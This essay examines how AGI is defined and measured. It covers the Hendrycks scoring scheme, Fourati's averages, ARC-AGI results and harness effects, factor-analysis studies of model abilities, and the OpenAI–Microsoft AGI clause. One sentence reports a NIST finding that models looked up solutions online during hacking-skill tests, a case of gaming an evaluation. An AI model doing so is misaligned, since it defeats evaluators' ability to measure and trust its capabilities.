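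How close GPT-6 Astra seems to AGI depends heavily on the benchmark. OpenAI reports scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench, as collected in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese analysis of the launch, describes AutomationBench as closer to real office procedures. It explains the spread by saying that Astra does best where the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, and still often fails when a process is long and its aim vague. The three scores are consistent with this explanation but aren't enough to establish it.

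### How "A Definition of AGI" scores a system

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the worst fault of GLUE by taking their list of abilities from an established theory, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. Each ability is worth 10 of the 100 points.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
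| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall the plot of a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List many uses of a pencil without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a drawn maze | 0 | 4 |
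| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Press a key as soon as a signal appears | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models, and nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 model such as Astra. The totals are therefore out of date, but they still show how the method works.

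Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and anyone can test a system by hand using the best materials available at the time. They expect this to make the definition last longer than an ordinary benchmark, since developers can't train a model on a known list of answers. However, two graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable, but they give no margin of error for the 57% score. Hanna and Bender ask what that margin is, and why a system at 99% would not count as AGI.

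The abilities come from psychology, but some of the tasks, much like GLUE's, come from whatever was available, in this case existing exams. Hanna and Bender noticed that the history questions cover European, American and world history, the same three divisions used in the American Advanced Placement exams for secondary-school pupils. A top mark in the US history exam earns one of the hundred points, provided the system passes checks for memorisation.

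*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues has a clear comparison group and draws on a century of experience in designing tests. The one gap it finds is that they don't state whether performing when prompted is enough. A model may plan a two-week trip perfectly on request but never notice by itself that a trip needs planning.

### What the total hides

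A system that scores 90% on all ten abilities has the same average as one that scores 100% on nine and zero on storing memories, but the second would forget its user's name from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues give the second system as an example, call its condition "amnesia", and recommend reporting the ten separate scores as well as the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different total. An ordinary average lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another, and Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate performance in all of them. The proposal uses a family of averages:

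Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how much a strength can compensate for a weakness. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and at p = 0.5 the system with nine perfect scores and a zero gets 81%. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores' product. That system's geometric mean is 0% because one of its scores is zero. The system with 90% on everything gets 90% whatever p is.

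Fourati averages the results over the whole range of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

Fourati's geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 depends heavily on how the calculation treats zeros. GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, and Fourati replaces every zero with a millionth of full marks to stop the formula from breaking down. With a number a million times smaller, the geometric mean would be about 4%. The 24% depends much less on this choice, since using true zeros would only lower it to about 22%. The paper also includes an imaginary model labelled "GPT-6?", which is GPT-5 with its memory score raised from 0% to 30%. It is unrelated to the GPT-6 models that OpenAI later released.

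A strict average such as the geometric mean might give a profoundly deaf historian a score of zero because of hearing alone. Fourati's argument that one missing ability can cripple a whole system is reasonable for memory but not for hearing. A better formula would have to account for which abilities a system can't do without, and that depends on what someone wants it to do.

Fourati supports the 24% score for GPT-5 with results from a separate test, a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10% on it, closer to 24% than to 58%. But two percentages can be close without measuring the same thing, as Wagstaff's example of irises and mushrooms shows. The match may also have been a coincidence of timing, since the best ARC-AGI-2 scores had passed 90% by late 2026.

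### Do tests made for people work on machines?

Hanna and Bender's main technical objection is that psychologists designed and checked these tests for people, so the tests may not be valid for machines unless someone checks them again. Their best example is the working-memory task in which the test-taker adds 40 to the list 10, 20, 30 and then reverses it. Bender joked that her Python script must be "1% AGI", since a trivial program can do this perfectly.

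The joke makes a serious point about validity. Reversing a list is a useful test for people because they find it hard to hold many items in mind, and those who do it well tend to do well at other tasks that need the same ability, such as mental arithmetic. A short program can reverse a list of a million numbers and do nothing else. A language model that passes the test may keep track of things well in general, or it may only have learned to reverse lists, and no one can tell which from the list task alone.

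Memorised answers are an easier problem. Hanna points out that study guides for the Advanced Placement history exam are widely available online, so a model may have learned the answers in training. Bender and Hanna also mention a report from the American standards agency NIST, which found models looking up solutions online during tests of hacking skill. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the problem and tell graders to reword questions and try similar ones. If a model can explain the end of the Cold War but fails when a grader asks about the same events from Poland's side, it probably learned an answer rather than the subject.

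The memory tests illustrate a deeper difficulty that rewording doesn't solve. Suppose a psychologist tells someone a story on Monday and asks about it on Tuesday. The person can answer only if they remember the story. A language model has a context window, which is the text it can take into account at once. If the window is large enough, an operator could paste in Monday's whole conversation before asking Tuesday's question. The model would answer perfectly, but it would be reading the story from the pasted text, so the test wouldn't have measured its memory.

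Hendrycks and colleagues discuss this trick too. They call it a "capability contortion", meaning that a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness, and they don't let it count. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. They also treat search tools as a cover for unreliable recall. Bender objects that a fair test of critical reading might well let a person use a library, and nobody would think the person was using it to hide a defect.

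Both sides have a point, because they want to know different things. Whether a system remembers last week's figures or looks them up doesn't matter to an employer who just needs the figures, but it does to a researcher who wants to know whether the system learns from experience. Graders therefore have to decide what counts as part of the system before they test it. Hendrycks and colleagues explained their decision about memory, but it was a decision about what AGI should be, and they couldn't have derived it from the human tests.

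The speed tests are harder to defend. Bender imagines a computer made of rocks and tides that could do everything an AGI should, but over geological ages, and asks whether its slowness would make it less intelligent. Hanna adds that a pocket calculator multiplies 9 by 10 by 11 faster than she can. Reaction time has some value as a measure of people because their nervous systems are roughly alike, but in a machine it may mainly reflect the hardware. Moving the same model to faster chips would raise its AGI score without changing any of its answers.

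Researchers can directly check whether a test is valid for machines by seeing whether its scores predict performance on different tasks. Dhar and colleagues compared models' results on the first two ARC tests with their ratings on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, and found that users did not consistently prefer the models with higher ARC scores. High ARC scores also did not reliably go with good results on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. These findings are evidence against treating an ARC score as a measure of all-round usefulness. They are weaker evidence about reasoning, since people may vote for a friendly tone. Still, this is the kind of study needed to address the objection, and Hendrycks and colleagues' paper doesn't include one for its own scores.

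"A Definition of AGI" concedes several other complaints: its examples are in English and reflect particular cultures, its knowledge questions are selective, and other weights would be reasonable. The paper also notes that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every area tested. That is well beyond an ordinary university graduate, so few of the people whom the definition calls "well-educated adults" would reach it.

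### Percentiles in "Levels of AGI"

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme compares machines with people more directly, using percentiles of skilled adults. Level 2, "Competent", means at least as good as the median skilled adult, and Level 3, "Expert", means the 90th percentile. A score of 41% on AutomationBench, by contrast, means little to someone who doesn't know how an office worker would do. Using percentiles partly answers Wagstaff's complaint, because a percentile means about the same for classifying irises as for classifying mushrooms.

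A system's rank against humans depends heavily on the comparison group. A chess program at the median of all adults only has to beat people who barely know the rules, while one at the median of tournament players is far stronger. The 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" therefore compares systems only with adults who have the relevant skill, such as fluent English speakers for a test of English writing.

Breadth is the weaker half of the scheme. A Level 2 AGI must reach the median on "most" cognitive tasks, but the paper does not list them. The same chatbots could therefore receive two ratings. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* summarises the paper as placing the systems of the day at "Competent" narrow AI, but the paper also listed ChatGPT as an "Emerging" AGI, its Level 1. A chatbot can receive both ratings because it may write short essays as well as a typical skilled adult but do worse on most other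 tasks.

The laboratory's later cognitive framework addresses that gap. 吴 describes it as dividing AGI into ten cognitive dimensions for evaluators to test. In principle, someone could combine the two schemes and give a system a percentile for each dimension. Ten percentiles would be more informative than a single level, but assigning a level would still require a rule for combining them. If the imagined office system were at the 99th percentile on nine dimensions and the 5th on memory, it would reach Level 4 under a rule that counts "most" dimensions but would not reach Level 2 under a rule that counts the worst one.

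### ARC-AGI and the speed of learning

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure intelligence as Chollet defines it, by how efficiently a system learns. In the first two versions, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. ARC Prize (2026), the organisation behind the tests, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games with no instructions, on 25 March 2026. The player has to explore, discover the goal and then reach it.

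| Test | Earlier score | Latest score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2, best competition entry | 24% in 2025 | 91.25% in December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, best general-purpose model | Below 1% in March 2026 | 100% in December 2026, with the maker's own memory system |

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2025 competition score, and The Decoder gives the March score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both of the latest scores. It also reports that the best entry reached 72.56% in a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, whose winning programs can run without the internet.

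These tests address several of Raji and colleagues' criticisms. They are based on a stated theory of intelligence, they use unfamiliar problems to make memorisation less useful, and ARC Prize tries them out on members of the public. About 500 people played the ARC-AGI-3 games before the launch. ARC Prize set the human standard for each level at the median number of actions taken by the players who finished it.

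ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With OpenAI's adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning between requests, and the adapter compressed long histories so that Astra could keep using earlier work.

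In this case, memory affected the score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with OpenAI's adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points above the 62.7% it scored at the highest setting with the standard harness. According to TNW, many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. But Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7%. OpenAI announced the 99.9% as the top of the test's range.

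It isn't obvious which harness gives a fairer comparison with people. The human players kept their memories between moves, and would surely have done worse if they had to forget everything except a page of notes. In that respect OpenAI's adapter is closer to the human conditions. ARC Prize also has good reasons for its standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. It now publishes both figures, which seems right, because one measures a model working from its own notes and the other measures a model using its maker's memory system.

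With OpenAI's adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after machines could finish the games, so it is hard to dismiss the result by saying the test was too easy from the start. But Astra was still far more expensive to run than a human brain. The 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, while ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses to play one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

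ARC Prize had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it wrote of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. A system that isn't an AGI may still pass a test that any AGI should pass, just as someone who can't drive may pass the eye test required for a licence. That is a reply to anyone who complains that ARC Prize, which is already planning harder tests, raises the standard whenever a machine meets it.

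### Which claims can a score support?

Benchmark scores can show improvement if testers keep the conditions the same. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and the newer Astra scored 62.7%, which is good evidence that Astra is better at working out unfamiliar games. Scores can also show that a system doesn't meet a particular definition of AGI. GPT-5 could not store new memories, so it wasn't an AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' standard, however well it did at mathematics.

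A percentage of the way to AGI is much harder to justify, because the points don't all take the same amount of work to gain. GPT-5 was 43 points short of 100%. Ten of those points were for storing memories, which might take one invention or decades of work, and the score doesn't show which. A low score can also be a misleading guide to how long progress will take, as ARC-AGI-3 shows. In March the best models scored below 1%, and The Decoder reported that the test's creators took this to show how far AI was from human adaptability. By early September, Astra had reached 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter.

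A claim about AGI also has to specify which system it is about. Days after Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. AGI Society notes that a stronger internal model had found the proof and Astra had helped to check it. Crediting Astra with the discovery treats the abilities of two systems as if they belonged to one, as many casual arguments about "AI" do.

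AGI Society states that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and that neither Brockman nor Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, named a test when they said in September that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had already proposed one. They chose ten very different tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of a system's generality. People can object to the choice of tasks, but they will be able to tell whether a system has passed.

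## Do the abilities of AI systems rise and fall together?

Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks would be an odd test of generality if success at one were unrelated to success at the others, because "general" would then refer only to a long list of separate tasks. Gignac and Szodorai proposed looking for a shared factor in the scores of many AI models, as Spearman had in schoolchildren's marks. Several groups have done so, and all found that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. They disagree about how many abilities underlie the scores and why the scores correlate.

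### What the studies found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 language models on 27 tasks, such as summarising news articles and solving school mathematics problems. The average correlation between scores on two tasks was 0.56. The researchers explained the scores by three factors (comprehension, reasoning and basic text prediction) and concluded that the abilities of language models are "not monolithic". The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models, but a second method produced much the same three factors.

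Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, seem to have found that the abilities of language models do rise and fall together. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after discarding near-copies. The average correlation across 12 tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. Among people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation.

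The two results differ less than they seem to. If 27 tasks correlate at 0.56 on average, a single dimension must account for at least 57% of the variation, even if there are several distinct factors. Burnell and colleagues' factors also correlate with one another; for example, comprehension and reasoning correlate at 0.51. As in Gould's argument about g, one can describe the same scores with or without a general factor.

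Most later studies use principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied it to 77 models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, and the research group Epoch AI applied it to its own collection of scores in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Studies from 2026 include Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, and *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues), which gives models text versions of psychologists' laboratory tasks.

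| Study | Models | Tests | Variation captured by the largest dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% (82% for all three factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variation that tests share |
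| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 | 39% |

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar figure of almost 70%, with up to three detectable factors. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the researchers used different methods and tests.

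The choice of tests matters a great deal. Some of Ilić and Gignac's tests overlap so much that they hardly count as separate, such as European history and American history, whose scores correlate at 0.97. Ilić and Gignac also had no tests of spatial ability, and they admit that a narrow set of tests may have inflated their general factor. But overlap can't fully explain the correlations. When Epoch AI sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones.

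Categories from human psychology fit AI systems badly. Ilić and Gignac expected to find four groups of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, but the scores supported only one group, which combined reading with specialised knowledge. Hou and colleagues sorted their tasks into five groups, such as working memory and social reasoning, and tested whether an AI model's scores on some tasks in a group helped to predict its score on another. These groups were not reliably better than random groups of the same size. The results are a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, who took their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. Their list can still serve as a checklist of things that people can do, but the evidence that it describes human minds well doesn't show that it also describes AI systems well.

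### Why might the scores correlate?

Suppose a researcher tests children aged four to fourteen without recording their ages. Shoe size will correlate strongly with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Studies of AI similarly mix small models with large ones and old models with new ones, and the larger and newer models are better at nearly everything.

Researchers can partly correct for the effects of a model's age and size. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute predicted each model's score from its release date and analysed only how far the model was above or below that prediction. The largest component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. Kearns did the same with size, measured by the number of parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), and the average correlation between tasks fell from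 0.64 to 0.48. Age and size each explain some of the pattern, but much of it remains.

Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is a stand-in for size, but the thesis's own results make this doubtful. Size accounted for less than half of the variation in that factor. The factor also split into two of roughly equal strength when Kearns only rescaled the scores, so that a gain near the top of the scale counted for more than the same gain in the middle. This happened even when the analysis ignored size.

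Other shared causes are harder to remove. One is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of similar models, the general component rises by nearly the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. Developers also train on overlapping collections of internet text, and all want good results on the same well-known benchmarks.

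Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, and they do so because customers want them all. Similarly, good food and good service tend to go together in restaurants because a rich owner can hire both a better cook and better waiters, even though better cooking doesn't improve the service.

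Some evidence favours the contingent world. Models score high on Epoch AI's second component, after the general one, if they are good at working independently on a computer but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all from Anthropic's Claude family. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and this didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence because the second component was only borderline significant.

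Training can also improve one ability while weakening another. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting ordinary text. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and found that gains on one benchmark sometimes came with losses on another. They found that one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark described the scores best. They also warn that many leaderboard entries are slightly altered copies of a few original models, so 4,000 entries provide much less evidence than 4,000 independent systems would.

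The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less convincing. The largest component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering, and the second figure comes from just four models. Correlations also tend to weaken when researchers compare only models of about the same age, just as shoe size would be a poor guide to vocabulary in a class of ten-year-olds.

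After removing the general component, Krakauer also found that seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative, which he takes as a sign of specialisation. Most of this pattern is an arithmetic result of removing the component. Because the component gives the five tests nearly equal weight, a model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, so a model that is above zero on some tests must be below it on others. This alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

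### Training copies of the same model

More correlations across finished models won't distinguish the deep world from the contingent one, just as more test scores couldn't distinguish Spearman's theory from Thomson's. But AI researchers, unlike psychologists, can copy their subjects and train each copy differently.

Suppose a laboratory makes twenty copies of a partly trained model. It trains ten of them further on a large set of chemistry problems and the other ten on the same amount of ordinary text. It then tests all twenty on contract law, music theory and route planning, using questions written after the training ended. If the abilities of AI systems are deeply linked, the chemistry copies should do better on everything, but they should improve only at chemistry if abilities usually rise together just because of how systems happen to be trained. The laboratory would have to repeat the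 experiment with other subjects, in case chemistry happens to share a lot with route planning. Most likely, practice in one subject would help some others a little.

Even if the model improved greatly at everything, that wouldn't prove it has a single faculty. It might learn from chemistry problems to read long questions carefully, which might then help it with contracts. This would resemble mutualism, in which separate abilities help one another develop. To look for a single faculty, researchers could also disable different parts of one model and see whether its abilities fail together or separately, much as neurologists study patients with brain injuries.

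Epoch AI suggests a cheaper approach, which is to find a test of an unusual skill that no developer has trained for and see whether the scores follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what companies train on, so they can't tell which skills developers haven't trained for. Hou and colleagues' laboratory tasks are a rough approximation, since there is little commercial demand for skills such as saying whether a letter matches the one two places back. The largest dimension captured only 39% of the variation on these tasks, less than in most studies of ordinary benchmarks. We would expect this in the contingent world, but the studies also used different models and methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

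### Jagged abilities

AI systems have jagged abilities if they are far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. This is compatible with the strong correlations, because a correlation shows whether the models that do better on one test also do better on another, not how well they do overall. If three models score 70, 80 and 90 on mathematics and, in the same order, 5, 10 and 15 on remembering past conversations, the two tests are perfectly correlated even though every model is terrible at remembering.

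Hou and colleagues compared models with human volunteers. The models repeated lists of nine digits correctly 75% of the time, and the people did so 33% of the time. When asked to reverse a list of only three digits, the models succeeded 61% of the time and the people 96%. The models' errors are stranger because the digits were still in their input while they answered.

Another task was based on the Stroop test, in which a person sees a colour word such as "red" printed in blue ink and has to name the ink colour. The models received the ink colour as a text label. When the word and the colour conflicted, people's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, while the models' fell from 93% to 56%. Larger models were not consistently more like humans.

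These were publicly downloadable models, and all but three answered without reasoning first, so the results are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. But stronger models are uneven too. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. GPT-6 Astra did far better on FrontierMath than on AutomationBench, but without human scores for both tests, we can't rule out that the gap partly reflects a difference in difficulty.

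In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, argue that we should expect such uneven profiles of ability. They build on Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which surpass people in some areas and fall far short in others. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", meaning only that it is unlike ours. Because a machine differs from us in structure, history and training, there is no reason to expect the same tasks to be easy for both.

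Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to use information to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. It comes in degrees along an enormous number of dimensions. To rank a person and a chatbot, someone would have to list the types of task, weight them and combine the results. A different list with different weights would be about as reasonable and might reverse the order. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same problem because its weights depend on the choice of reference machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore want to drop the usual progression from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence.

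This is a strong argument against placing humans and machines on one scale, but a weaker one against ranking AI models. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that a single number loses more information the more weakly abilities correlate. Among current language models, abilities correlate strongly. Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one index and finds that it predicts the separate scores quite well, but warns that a highly specialised model can score low on the index and still be very capable in its own field. A machine that beat people at every task they care about would rank above them however the tasks were weighted.

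Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a bizarre mistake, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it. They also argue that a high score on an IQ test does not show that a system has broad abilities. Their point about mistakes seems right when the mistakes are isolated, but a system that often misreads contracts is bad at reading them, however strange or familiar its intelligence may be.

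### One system or many?

Bender claims that the technologies people call AI are separate, purpose-built systems. She argues that the shared label creates an illusion, because one thing that could fold proteins, play chess and translate would seem able to learn flexibly. She is right about the label, since calling a face-matching program and a chess program "AI" does not make the first any better at chess.

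However, her account of generality leaves out large language models, the most important current systems. She distinguishes three things that researchers mean by generalisation. The first is that a system can handle new examples of the task it was trained on. The second is that the same kind of algorithm works for many tasks, with a separate system trained for each. The third is the hope for an algorithm that learns as flexibly as people do. Large language models fall between the second and the third, because one trained system does many different tasks but doesn't learn from experience the way a person does.

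The history of AI includes both specialised and general systems. Epoch AI points out that AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but useless for anything else, which fits Bender's description. Language models, trained to predict the next piece of largely unselected web text, later outdid specialised programs at many language tasks. Some prominent specialised models remain, such as OpenAI's Codex series for programming, but Epoch AI thinks models meant to handle every kind of task now dominate the field. When Google released Gemini 3, for example, it published a table showing the model leading on nineteen varied benchmarks.

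Krakauer notes that newer general-purpose models hand over some of their reasoning to outside tools, and Bender could fairly cite this as evidence that they are collections of separate, purpose-built systems. But human specialists also rely on tools, and nobody considers a biologist with a microscope to be two separate systems.

Bender might answer that a language model does have a single purpose, to produce likely text. But if producing text is enough to solve a hard mathematics problem and draft a tax return, then a system can be built for a single purpose without being narrow.

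Individual models have broad abilities, and test scores are correlated across models, but neither fact shows that a model has a unitary intelligence. One set of parameters could contain a common ability that serves both mathematics and tax law, or many separate skills that its developers paid to add. A customer might never notice the difference, but it matters for forecasts. Epoch AI expects that, if the skills are separate, models will keep improving at nearly everything only as long as developers can afford to work on each one.

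## Is AGI a marketing term?

Improving models skill by skill is expensive, and several companies that raise money for it tell investors and governments that they are building AGI. Hanna and Bender think the term serves largely to attract money. They call it vague and argue that people define it in ways that suit their own finances, and that the promise of something powerful but undefined brings in public as well as private money. Their book *The AI Con*, also from 2025, makes much the same case against the term "AI". In the essay, they suggest that "AGI" now inspires the awe that "AI" did before marketers overused it.

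Hanna and Bender's argument requires that the meaning of AGI changes with the interests of the people who use it, not just that the term is vague. "Middle-aged" is also vague, but few people profit from shifting its boundaries. The contracts between OpenAI and Microsoft are the best place to check whether AGI's meaning shifts in this way, because for several years large sums depended on how the term was defined.

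### The AGI clause

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI by economically valuable work. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Willison (2026) traces how the terms changed after that. On a web page about its structure, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, OpenAI explained that its board would decide when it had built an AGI as the charter defines it, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover it.

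Microsoft was therefore helping to pay for a technology that it might lose once the work succeeded. A declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board could have cut it off from future models, according to Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation*. The condition was vague, and OpenAI judged whether it had been met. Siegler calls this a huge conflict of interest, although he notes that the board had to consult Microsoft. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder, the clause was originally meant to keep a potentially powerful technology out of commercial use. If so, the term entered the contract as a safeguard and not as a way to raise money.

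A 2023 agreement changed the test for whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. The news site The Information, which Willison quotes, reported that OpenAI would achieve it "only when" it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Hanna and Bender present this as the two companies' definition of AGI. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* more carefully describes the profit requirement as a second condition, added to one much like the charter's. A system had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also be able to generate those profits.

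A weather-forecasting program that earned $100 billion would not have counted as AGI, because it does only one kind of work. But if five companies sold equally good versions of the imagined office system, and competition lowered the price until none of them made much profit, OpenAI's version would have failed the contract's test. A sole supplier with the same system might have passed. The profit condition protected investors, because OpenAI could not declare AGI until it was able to earn them their full returns.

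The condition is also hard to apply. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. But the reported wording required only the ability to generate the profits, so the companies could have ended up arguing over a forecast.

OpenAI restructured itself in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission as well as profit. On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft, under which an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and much still depended on the panel's verdict. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published matching announcements of another agreement, in which no terms depended on a verdict about AGI.

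| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | The announcements do not mention them |
| Where OpenAI could sell access to its models for other software | Only on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, until AGI (with an exception for US national security customers) | On any cloud service |
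| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The October agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI without OpenAI, which The Decoder reports had been off the table until 2030.

The panel removed the worst of the conflict of interest. Siegler doubted that any panel could define AGI when the companies could not, and asked who would sit on it. The first doubt is slightly unfair, because the panel would have had a definition to work from. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that their contract defined AGI and that the definition was unchanged. But their October announcement neither gave the definition nor named the panel's members, so outsiders could not have checked the panel's work.

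A panel could not remove the companies' reasons to argue, either. If OpenAI had owed Microsoft 20% of $30 billion in yearly revenue, verification one year earlier would have saved OpenAI $6 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount. Each company would therefore have had a strong reason to read the definition in its own favor.

Under the April agreement, OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause was dead. Neither company's announcement mentions AGI. Siegler relates that Brockman told reporters in September that the term no longer had a contractual trigger. The immediate cause of the change was commercial and had little to do with machine intelligence. OpenAI wanted to offer products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft feared that this would violate their contract, according to a report by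 The Information summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

This history supports Hanna and Bender on an important point. Within eight years, OpenAI went from a definition of AGI based on work, to one that also required enough profit for its investors, to a panel's verdict, to a contract that didn't use the term. The two companies with the most money at stake replaced AGI with dates and a cap. But they might have preferred dates even to a very clear definition, because it is hard to plan around an event that could happen in any year, and both announcements stress predictability.

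The $100 billion condition is a contract term and shouldn't be read as a theory of intelligence. OpenAI's engineers need not have believed that intelligence is a matter of profit. Similarly, an insurance policy may define a storm by a minimum wind speed so that both sides know when the insurer has to pay, and meteorologists don't have to adopt that definition. But meteorologists can measure the wind independently of the policy, while AGI has no accepted measure outside the contract.

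### What company leaders say about the word

Hanna and Bender open with the example of Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank. On 21 January 2025, he stood beside President Trump at the launch of Stargate, an AI infrastructure investment plan that SoftBank was backing. Son said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and was not even the goal, because artificial superintelligence would follow and solve problems that nobody had expected to solve. He called it "the beginning of our golden age". Because Son gave the audience no way to tell whether AGI had arrived, his statement was nearly useless as a forecast, though it was useful for promotion.

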